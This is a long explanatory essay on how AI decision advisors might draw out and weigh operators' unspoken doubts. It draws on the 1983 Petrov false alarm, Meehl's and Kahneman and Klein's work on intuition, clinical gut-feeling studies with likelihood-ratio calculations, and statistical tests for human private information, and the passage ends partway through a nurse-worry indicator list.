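# Designing AI advisors that draw out and weigh human operators' unspoken doubts

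## What an unspoken doubt is and why an AI advisor might ask for it

An AI advisor is a system that recommends a decision or action, such as a diagnosis, a drug dose or a change of course, which a person may accept, change or reject. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and answers for the outcome, such as a doctor, nurse or pilot. Operators sometimes have unspoken doubts, meaning they sense that a recommendation or the whole situation is wrong but keep quiet, because they cannot say why or because objecting would have bad consequences for them. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out the doubt in a form that others can use. Whether an advisor should attempt it depends on whether operators' doubts contain useful information, a question psychologists were debating, in other terms, decades before anyone built an AI advisor.

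### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites when the computer reported a launch from the United States. It then reported four more, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but Petrov told higher command that the alarm was false. He could not prove it, and in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he put the odds at 50-50. He learned that he was right after 23 minutes, by which time real missiles would have struck. His superiors reprimanded him a few days later, officially for mistakes in the logbook.

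Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, and that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that people still questioned its reliability. The picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. The BBC adds that radar operators told him they had registered nothing, although his instructions were to go by the computer. Most of what Petrov weighed was not in the satellite data that the algorithm processed.

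Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but he did not know what had caused it. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, at a time of year when the sun, the field and the satellite could line up.

Petrov's one success is not evidence that operators' hunches deserve trust. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have had a perfect record. Disbelief was also common. Podvig describes an episode in the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet command centres, and all but one recognised it as an error. To judge Petrov's instinct, we would need to know what he would have done during a real attack, and nobody can know that. The stakes were also lower than in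 the popular story. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), at least three further layers of command stood above Petrov's centre, and the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear detonations on its own soil before launching anything.

### Doubts, disagreements, private information and dislike

A medical example helps separate several situations that can all look like a doctor disagreeing with a computer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open.

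Suppose Parker argues that this patient's risk of bleeding outweighs the risk from so small a clot. This is a reasoned disagreement that a colleague can check. It may add no new information, since the system might already have considered the patient's bleeding history and weighed it differently.

Suppose instead that the patient has told Parker about a bad experience with blood thinners that nobody entered in the record. Parker then has private information, which is information that helps predict the outcome and that the operator knows but the advisor has not used. Pozzi and colleagues think clinicians are especially well placed to notice such information, because patients describe their illness in ways that do not always fit the categories a system can process.

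Parker might also look at the patient and feel, without knowing why, that the full dose is a mistake. This doubt with no stated reason may rest on private information that Parker has taken in without noticing, or on nothing at all, and Parker cannot tell which.

Or Parker may resent advice from software. That resentment has nothing to do with the patient, so it will arise about as often when the recommendation is right as when it is wrong, and it cannot help anyone identify the bad recommendations.

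Each kind of doubt needs a different remedy. Someone can add a missing fact to the record and run the system again, and two doctors can argue over a reason. A doubt without a reason is harder to handle because there is nothing to check, and an advisor that accepts only explained objections will never receive it.

Much of the worry about AI advice concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AI advisors usually give a single authoritative recommendation with a persuasive explanation, which Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza observe in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* can encourage passive acceptance. They also cite a survey of knowledge workers in which those most confident in their AI tools reported the least independent verification. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is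 not. An operator who rejects all advice avoids automation bias but is no closer to appropriate reliance. Asking operators for their doubts could cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it made them reject good and bad recommendations alike.

### The case for the formula

The sceptical position goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The forecast outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. This should worry anyone who plans to build an advisor around private information.

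Formulas also did better than clinicians in later counts, but the results were less lopsided. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, in which the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

This is largely because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic using personality-test scores. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained no information about psychosis beyond what came from the clinician, but it weighted the scores the same way every time, which the clinician did not.

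Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine data, whatever the source of the data. An operator's doubt, such as a nurse's unease, can therefore go into a formula like any other variable. Meehl's findings are a reason not to let that doubt settle the matter on its own, but they don't justify ignoring it or leaving it unrecorded.

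Meehl also admitted an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula predicts with high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would set the formula aside for the evening. The example works because broken legs are too rare to have shaped the formula, nobody disputes that the leg is broken, and a broken leg almost rules out the trip. An unexplained doubt may well concern something just as rare, but other people can't verify it as they can a broken leg, and no one knows how strongly it should count. Many worthless hunches must also feel just as convincing to the people who have them.

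### The case for the expert

In a 1986 study, Gary Klein and his colleagues expected skilled commanders of firefighting crews to choose between two plans, but found that they usually came up with only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire, imagined carrying out the obvious plan, changed it if it had a flaw, and turned to another plan only if the flaw couldn't be fixed. Klein's group attributed this to tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words.

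The closest example to an AI advisor on a ward comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could spot a life-threatening infection in a newborn before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not say how they did it when asked. The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) used the same style of interview, the Critical Decision method, with 14 expert nurses and 5 less experienced ones from three hospitals.

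The nurses gave useful answers when asked about a specific baby, but not when asked "Why do you think so?" This suggests that an AI advisor might do better to ask operators about specific cases.

These studies show that a person can respond to real cues without being able to name them, but not how often such a person is right. Interviews about remembered infections leave out the babies who worried a nurse and turned out to be fine, so measuring accuracy requires studies of clinicians' gut feelings that count both correct worries and false alarms. The choice of nurses also biases the results in favor of intuition, because managers in Miletello's study had nominated the experts for their skill at assessing patients.

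### Where the two sides agreed

Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. When he and Klein set out to examine their differences, both expected to disagree on many issues, but they ended up endorsing the same two conditions for trusting an intuition.

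The environment must be regular, meaning it offers valid cues to what will happen, even if no one can list them. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. On their account, fires and sick infants meet the first condition, but share prices and long-range political forecasts do not. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected patients and made his own predictions come true.

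Neither list includes how sure the operator feels. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is correct, because people can't tell from the inside whether they are drawing on skill or guessing. An advisor that asks "how certain are you?" and acts on the most confident answers may therefore be acting on guesses.

Expertise also varies by task within a profession. Nurses and physicians have genuine expertise in some tasks but not in others, which Kahneman and Klein regard as normal. Petrov's expertise was similarly uneven. He and his colleagues had seen enough malfunctions to learn what unreliable equipment looks like, but nobody had ever watched a nuclear war begin, so he had no feedback to correct his view of how one would start, however sensible that view was.

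The two authors also think that algorithms clearly outperform people when cues are so weak that only a consistent method can exploit them, and when the environment is so predictable that people do worse mainly because their attention sometimes lapses. Operators' doubts should be most useful between these extremes, when the cues are strong enough for an operator to learn but the advisor doesn't have them. Such cases probably become rarer as advisors take in more information. Goldberg's formulas used 11 test scores. If a system also reads the nursing notes, the nurse knows less that the system doesn't.

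### What silence means

An advisor that only recommends has no effect until the operator acts. A doctor who distrusts the suggested drug can simply not prescribe it. If the doubt was sound, this patient is spared the wrong drug, but nobody else hears about the doubt, and the next doctor gets the same recommendation.

Other systems act unless someone stops them. A pump, for example, might change a dose after a minute if no one presses a button. The log will look the same whether the nurse agreed, was at another bedside, or felt uneasy but was reluctant to interfere. Automation bias is more dangerous with this design because a mistaken action goes ahead if the operator simply does nothing.

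Accounts of Petrov's night differ on whether his silence would have stopped the alarm. In the BBC version, the alarm depended on him to pass it on, so silence would have stopped it. Podvig concludes that the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, in which case silence would have left it uncorrected before the General Staff. A launch, however, required a human decision. Podvig notes that in the 1980s Soviet planners discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would issue the launch order automatically once certain conditions held. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

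The two designs can be hard to tell apart in use. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a tired operator will treat the advisor as something that acts unless stopped, even if the manual describes it differently. An advisor that does act by default has to ask for doubts while there is still time to stop the action, and its designer cannot count a missing answer as agreement.

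The designer first has to find out whether operators' doubts are informative in the given setting, and then choose how and when to collect them. Operators have to be able to voice a doubt without being penalized, a problem that airlines have worked on through cockpit procedure. Someone must then weigh the doubt against the model's recommendation and decide what should be done about it. The last step is to test whether outcomes improve.

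## Finding out whether operators' doubts carry information

Researchers have asked doctors and nurses to record their unease about thousands of patients, then checked how often the unease was right. None of the studies involved an AI advisor. The closest equivalent is the clinician's own reasoned assessment, or a simple risk score, that conflicted with the unease. Unease predicted patients' outcomes very well in some studies and not at all in others. Much of this variation is due to differences in what the researchers counted as unease and what they compared it with.

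### Two infections for 44 false alarms

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed data on 3,890 children with an acute illness who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor separately reported whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why ("unsure" counted as a yes). A panel that did not know the doctors' answers later decided which children had had a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis, that kept them in hospital for at least 24 hours.

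The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not severely ill. These cases are interesting because a gut feeling that something was wrong would contradict the doctor's own assessment.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a doubt occurs when something is wrong than when nothing is. Doctors had the feeling for 2 of the 6 infected children (33.3%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.31%), so the likelihood ratio is 25.5.

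Before anyone asked about the feeling, the odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying them by the ratio of 25.5 gives 1 to 22, which is the 2 to 44 in the top row. The chance of serious infection after a gut feeling was therefore 2 in 46, or 4.3%. The doctors' feeling was a strong signal, but serious infection was so rare that the feeling was still wrong 22 times for every time it was right. If the same ratio held on a ward where one patient in 20 had the condition, a gut feeling would raise the chance from 5% to 57%.

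The absence of a feeling is much less informative. Four of the six infections were in children the doctor felt nothing unusual about, and the chance of infection among such children fell only from 0.2% to 0.1%.

This result depends on two children. If the doctor had felt no concern about one of them, the ratio would have been about 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0. Even the low end would be respectable for a medical sign, but 25 is too uncertain to build into an advisor.

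The doctors did not always act on their gut feelings. Of the 21 children in the whole study who had a serious infection, nine went home from the first visit without a referral, and doctors had a gut feeling about four of those nine. In those four cases, an advisor that asked about doubts might have learned of one it could weigh.

Apart from a history of convulsions, the strongest predictor of doctors' gut feelings was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing and weight loss also contributed. A form that includes questions for the parents can capture all of these, so that the doctor is no longer the only one with this information. But the features that Van den Bruel and colleagues recorded explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so a form would not have captured everything.

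### Alarm in general practice

Spanish general practitioners felt a sense of alarm much more often, in 22% of consultations, and a sense of reassurance in 75%. These figures come from *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022), in which 155 doctors filled in a questionnaire after seeing a total of 1,487 adults with new complaints.

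The researchers could follow 1,385 of the patients, and within two months 64 of them had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. Doctors had felt alarm for 59% of these 64 (about 38 patients) and 21% of the rest (about 270 false alarms), a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Of the patients who had alarmed their doctors, 12.2% had a serious diagnosis, compared with 4.6% of all those followed.

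Some of that alarm could have been a response to the patient's old age or to a worrying symptom. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, symptoms associated with cancer, and the type and length of the visit, and the odds of a serious diagnosis were still 5.3 times higher after alarm than after reassurance. They did not adjust for examination findings or laboratory results, so the study does not show how much the alarm would help an advisor that already has them.

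*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four European studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling as when the doctor had not (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

The 4.24 is an odds ratio and can't be compared directly with the 25.5 from Flanders, which is a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio converts the odds before asking into the odds after a yes. An odds ratio compares the odds after a yes with the odds after a no, so it is the larger of the two for any informative doubt. The Flemish table gives an odds ratio of about 38, and the unadjusted Spanish figures give an odds ratio of 5.6 with a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The cancer result is therefore close to the Spanish one and far weaker than the Flemish one.

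Results also varied across the four cancer studies. The Danish study found the weakest association, with an odds ratio of 1.94. Its patients were all on a special referral pathway for vague but serious symptoms, so someone had already worried about each of them. That may be why further worry did little to distinguish patients who had cancer from those who didn't. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio rises to 5.43, and the results of the other three agree closely.

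### Nurses' worry on the ward

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four units at the Mayo Clinic to give every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift, and to update it if it changed. Scores of 0 and 1 meant the patient was not deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. A single number is quick to record, but cruder than a checklist of worry signs, the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale or the charting patterns behind the CONCERN trial. The nurses returned 93% of the forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts.

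On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. In the 24 hours after a score of 3 or 4, the chance was 2.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8. After a score of 4, the highest possible, it was 5.8%, with a ratio of 40.4. As in Flanders, most alarms did not lead to the feared outcome.

Transfer is a narrow measure of whether a nurse was right, so reviewers also examined the 492 occasions on which a nurse had scored a patient 3 or 4, or had scored a 2 and asked for someone to come to the bedside. Three reviewers read each case without seeing the score, and in 380 cases (77%) at least two agreed that the patient was deteriorating. They confirmed 68% of alarms from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those from more experienced nurses, a barely statistically significant difference (P = 0.04).

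Worried nurses were right 77% of the time, but the reviewers did not check patients whom nobody had flagged, so the number of deteriorations the nurses missed is unknown.

A larger gap is that Romero-Brufau and colleagues did not test whether adding nurses' worry to an early warning score improved predictions for the same patients. Hospitals compute these scores from vital signs to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Without that test, nobody can tell from this study whether the nurses noticed anything that the vital signs had not already shown. The researchers point out that worry predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores do, but the results for those scores came from other patients in other hospitals.

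### Doubts that added little

*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) reports on 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Forty-six had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling in 23 of these cases and in 19 of the other 116, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1.

Urbane and colleagues call this "not significantly predictive", which is harsher than their data support. The confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1, so the feeling did carry some information. The more damaging result is that in 21 of the 23 correct alarms the doctor had also ticked at least one standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. A program that read the ticked boxes could have flagged those 21 children without the doctor's gut feeling, which could have been the only warning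 for the other two.

In Riga, doctors' feelings of reassurance were more informative than their feelings of alarm. The doctors felt confident that 46 of the children had a harmless illness, and only two of those had a serious infection, compared with 28% of the whole sample. A designer who asks operators only "is anything wrong?" would not learn when they feel confident that nothing is.

The largest and most discouraging study is *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018). It followed 8,394 children who came to English general practices with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children in those cases were hospitalized with a respiratory infection, compared with 0.7% of the rest (odds ratio 2.47).

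The researchers then added other predictors of admission to the model, including age, asthma, vomiting, temperature, wheeze and recession (the skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath). The odds ratio for gut feeling fell to 1.11, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.89. Wheeze and recession accounted for much of the fall, so the clinicians had apparently been responding to signs they had also recorded. For admissions within seven days, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.62, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.14, so gut feeling could still modestly improve short-term prediction.

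Although clinicians' gut feelings had little predictive value, they had a large effect on treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26% of the others, and the association remained strong after adjustment for how ill the children seemed.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How often clinicians felt doubt | Chance of the outcome overall | Chance after a doubt | Likelihood ratio |
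|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, children judged not severely ill | 1.4% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 25.5 |
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, worry score of 3 or 4 | under 2% of shifts | 0.15% a day | 2.6% | 17.8 |
| Urbane and colleagues | 26% | 28% | 55% | 3.1 |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | 22% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 2.8 |
| Turnbull and colleagues, before adjustment | 20% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.9 |

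The last ratio is calculated from the published counts. The rare doubts have the high likelihood ratios, partly because of how the ratio is calculated. If operators have doubts about 20% of the fine cases, the ratio can't exceed 5, even if they have doubts about every bad case. The Flemish doctors had doubts about 1.3% of the healthy children, so their ratio could have been as high as about 76.

How often people report doubt depends on the question. In Flanders the doctors recorded a feeling separately from their clinical impression, and the ratio of 25.5 covers only cases where the two conflicted. In England the clinicians answered yes or no to "something is wrong" at the end of a form, just after entering the child's symptoms. Over half of the children who got a yes had crackles in the chest, compared with 10% of the others. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that many clinicians took "something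 is wrong" to mean that the child was significantly ill. Similarly, many hospitals list nurse worry as a reason to call for help, but *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the meaning of worry is not always clear.

A stricter question may not be enough. The English researchers also tried the Flemish definition, a gut feeling despite an impression of mild illness, and found an odds ratio of 1.26. But only 242 children had both a low severity score and a gut feeling, and about two hospital admissions would be expected among any 242 children in the study. The confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 4.13, so the signal could be harmful, useless or fairly good.

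The studies also differ in what they compared the doubt with, which matters more for designing an advisor. The Flemish study compared it with a single yes-or-no judgment. A doctor might have noticed fast breathing, ticked "not serious" anyway, and kept a bad feeling because of the breathing. The ratio of 25.5 would then partly reflect information an advisor could read from the chart. The English study compared the feeling with the individual signs and found that it added almost nothing. The value of a doubt therefore depends on what information the advisor already has. The same clinician's unease could help an advisor that has only age and temperature but be redundant for one that also has the chest examination.

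Familiarity with the patient may matter too. Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, held group discussions with 28 Dutch general practitioners, who described alarm as a mismatch between the patient and the picture they expected, much of which came from knowing the patient and the family. Urbane and colleagues suggest that their result may have been weaker partly because the emergency doctors in Riga had mostly never met the child before.

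Experienced clinicians' gut feelings were more accurate in some studies but not in others. Experience went with better accuracy among the Mayo nurses. In a Dutch cancer study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues review, 43% of the patients whom doctors with over 15 years' experience referred on a gut feeling had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the intervals overlapped. Senior Flemish clinicians were no more accurate than juniors and had these feelings less often. An advisor that gives more weight to senior staff by default would therefore rely on a pattern that may not hold where it is used.

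### When the worried person helps to produce the outcome

Nurses who worry about a patient act on that worry. At the Mayo Clinic, when the worry score rose to 4 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or other provider 98% of the time, and a call to the hospital's rapid response team followed within 24 hours in 63% of cases. Such calls can lead to a transfer to intensive care, the outcome the worry was supposed to predict.

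Doubts that carry no information can look informative if voicing them changes the outcome being measured. Suppose nurses worry about 100 of 1,000 patients at random, and 1% of patients need intensive care whatever the nurses think. That gives one transfer among the 100 and nine among the other 900. If the nurses' calls then lead cautious doctors to transfer five more of the 100, there are six transfers after worry and nine without it. The likelihood ratio is about 4.2, even though the worry was random.

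Diagnoses have the same weakness, because doctors find more disease where they look for it. The Spanish doctors sent 31% of patients for radiology after a sense of alarm, compared with 20% after reassurance, and also made more referrals after alarm. In a Norwegian study in the cancer review, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients when they suspected cancer and 30.6% when they did not. Longer follow-up helps a little, because undetected disease has time to become apparent. In Spain the adjusted odds ratio fell from 5.3 at two months to 3.7 at six, as we would expect if alarm had partly just led to earlier diagnoses, though other explanations are possible.

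The bias can also make doubts look less accurate than they were. If a worried nurse fetches a doctor and early treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the log records a false alarm. The Mayo reviewers allowed for this by counting any real deterioration that deserved a bedside visit, whether or not a transfer followed.

In the English cohort, clinicians immediately referred 3.4% of the children they had a gut feeling about for admission, compared with 0.2% of the others. These referrals should have made the feeling look more predictive than it was, yet the adjusted result still showed almost no effect. Antibiotics could have hidden a real effect by keeping children out of hospital, but Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies, one of adults and one of children, in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

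A blinded panel solves only part of the problem. In Flanders the panel did not know about the gut feelings, but a child counted as seriously infected only after a day in hospital, and doctors were more likely to refer the children who gave them the feeling. It is better to measure something the worried person cannot bring about, such as death, or the result of a test that every patient has whether or not anyone has doubts. Where people must judge the outcome, they should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody had doubts. Hiding the doubts from the treating team would further reduce their influence on the outcome, but it is hard to defend when a nurse thinks a patient is about to collapse.

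### Adding the doubt to the model

A designer can't tell from any of these numbers whether doubts will help a particular advisor in a particular hospital. That requires local records in which operators reported their doubts, or said they had none, for every case before anyone knew the outcome. The designer can then test whether those reports predict which recommendations were wrong, using a definition of "wrong" fixed in advance.

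A simple model is

log-odds of a bad outcome = a + b × (log-odds from the advisor) + c × (doubt),

where doubt is 1 or 0. Fit it on past cases with and without the last term, then compare the two versions on later cases that played no part in the fitting. Raising the number e to the power c gives the odds ratio for a doubt among cases that the advisor rates as equally risky. In the English cohort, adding the clinical signs took the equivalent of c from about 0.9 to 0.1.

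One common measure of the gain is the mean squared error: subtract the outcome (1 or 0) from the predicted probability, square the difference and average over all cases. This measure can greatly understate the value of a rare doubt. In the Flemish table, predictions that use the gut feeling have a mean squared error only 1.4% lower than predictions that give all 3,369 children the same risk, yet the feeling would have flagged a third of the missed infections. It is better to report the error together with the numbers of bad cases caught and false alarms.

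### Pairs of patients who look the same

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more direct test. If two patients have identical inputs, every algorithm that uses only those inputs must give them the same prediction. A person who can still tell which of the two is in danger must be using other information. The hypothesis to reject is that the outcome Y and the person's judgment Ŷ are independent given the inputs X.

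Suppose that an advisor has recommended sending 200 patients home, and a nurse has recorded a doubt, or no doubt, about each. The test goes like this:

1. Match the patients into 100 pairs with identical inputs, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Count the nurse's errors. A doubt about a patient who recovers is an error, and so is no doubt about a patient who comes back seriously ill.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the nurse's two answers. Count the errors again.
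4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled answers do as well as the real ones.

In one pair of patients, the nurse had a doubt about the first, who came back seriously ill, and none about the second, who recovered. Both answers were right, and swapping them would make both wrong. In most pairs, a swap wouldn't change the number of errors, because both patients had the same outcome or the nurse gave the same answer about both. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, this is true of 94. In five of the other six, the nurse had a doubt about the patient who came back seriously ill, and in one, about the patient who recovered.

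If the nurse had no information beyond the advisor's inputs, each of the six pairs would be a coin toss, with 64 equally likely outcomes overall. One outcome has all six right, and six outcomes have five right. The test breaks ties at random, so it counts the one better result and half of the six equal ones, which makes 4 in 64, or about 6%. That is suggestive, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold.

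Alur and colleagues got this same tally, five to one, from the first 100 pairs in their data, and their 1,000 random shuffles gave a p-value of 0.061. The data covered 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, and the algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score with nine inputs such as pulse and blood pressure. With 1,000 pairs, each made up of two patients with identical values on all nine inputs, the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right in 42 of the pairs that mattered and wrong in 2, which gave a p-value below 0.001.

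The same physicians were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have been correct 66% of the time. So people who are less accurate than a formula on average can still know something that the formula does not use. For example, the score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which a physician can ask about.

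The test can show that private information exists, but not how much it is worth. It also needs many bad outcomes, because only pairs with different outcomes count. The Flemish study, with six infections, would probably have yielded two useful pairs, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Failing to find private information in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

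Identical pairs also become scarce as the number of inputs grows, and if an advisor reads the whole record, there may be no two patients alike. Alur and colleagues mention matching patients on the advisor's prediction instead. This supports a weaker claim, since a better model might extract the same information from the record. The weaker claim is usually enough for someone deciding whether to add doubts to the advisor already in use.

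The test also doesn't account for a worried person who affects the outcome. In the bleeding study, a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, which reduces the problem. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to human staff who advise college students and whose job is to change the outcome. A link between what the staff did and how similar students later fared could mean that the staff chose the right students to help, or only that the help worked regardless of who received it.

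### Groups that a model cannot separate

Exact twins are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024) look for larger groups of cases that are alike for the purpose of prediction. They fix a class of models and call a group indistinguishable if every model's predictions have negligible covariance with the outcome within that group. They then check whether the person's judgments still covary with the outcome there.

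If operators' judgments covary with outcomes within a group, predicting outcomes from those judgments gives a lower mean squared error in that group than any model in the class. The reduction is at least four times the squared covariance, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Suppose that in one group nurses have doubts about 10% of patients, 10% of patients deteriorate, and 6% both raise doubts and deteriorate. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 before the allowance, from an error of about 0.09.

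They applied the idea to 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms marked the same 148 images, nearly 30%, as positive. Within that group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients, while the algorithms cleared none. But the radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases.

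The radiologists had only the X-ray that the algorithms had, so they added information by reading the image differently. That information still counts as private here because the algorithms had not used it, but a better algorithm could extract it from the same image.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used this method to sort the bleeding patients into seven groups that no simple decision tree could divide further. Within the groups, physicians' decisions were still related to the outcome. The researchers then, as a designer would, fitted predictions with and without the physicians' decisions on 2,893 patients and tested them on another 724. The mean squared error was 0.1362 with the decisions and 0.1442 without, which was not a significant improvement. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, although an interval for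 the difference, computed on the same patients, would have been a more precise comparison.

The physicians' information was more useful in some groups than in others. One rule left decisions about a single group to the physicians and automated them for the other 86% of patients. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and cut the admission rate among those who didn't from 77.0% to 53.6%. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need it, so a hospital could not adopt the rule as it stands. The figures are probably too optimistic as well, because Alur and colleagues chose the rule from 2,187 candidates using the same 724 patients on whom they measured it.

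## Choosing how to collect a doubt

A designer who knows that operators' doubts carry information still has to decide how to collect them. A nurse could enter a number, tick signs on a list, type a sentence, answer a language model's questions, or imagine that the treatment has failed and say why. The hospital could also infer the nurse's worry, without asking, from how often the nurse checks a patient's blood pressure.

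These methods differ mostly in how much the operator has to put into words. Putting a doubt into words makes it easier for other people to check and act on. But the operator may not be able to explain it, and trying to do so takes time and can change their judgment.

### A single rating

The Worry Factor is a 0-to-4 score that Romero-Brufau and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic. It takes very little effort to use, since a nurse who can't explain a worry can still enter a 3. Nurses helped to design the scale in ten focus groups and found five levels clearer than the seven first planned. The scale also has a fixed line between patients who are deteriorating and those who are not, which helps because one nurse may say "fairly worried" where another would say "slightly worried".

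The drawback is that the doctor can't tell from a rating of 3 what to look for. The rating also doesn't show whether the nurse has noticed something new or is reacting to a fast pulse that the advisor has already taken into account.

The wording of the question also matters. The Worry Factor is about the patient, so a nurse might enter a 4 while fully agreeing with a recommendation to move that patient to intensive care. Conversely, Dr. Parker could have a bad feeling about the full dose of blood thinners even if the patient looks well. To catch bad recommendations, an advisor should ask "How uneasy are you about giving this dose?" rather than "How worried are you about this patient?" The Mayo nurses answered a question about the patient, so their accuracy may not carry over to doubts about a recommendation.

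### A list of cues

The best-studied list is the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. It grew out of a literature review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, who sorted 37 signs behind nurses' worry into ten groups. The score has nine indicators:

- a change in breathing
- a change in circulation
- a change in temperature
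- a change in mentation (how alert and clear-headed the patient is)
- agitation
- pain
- an unexpected trajectory, such as a recovery that has stalled
- the patient saying that they do not feel well
- the nurse's own subjective observations

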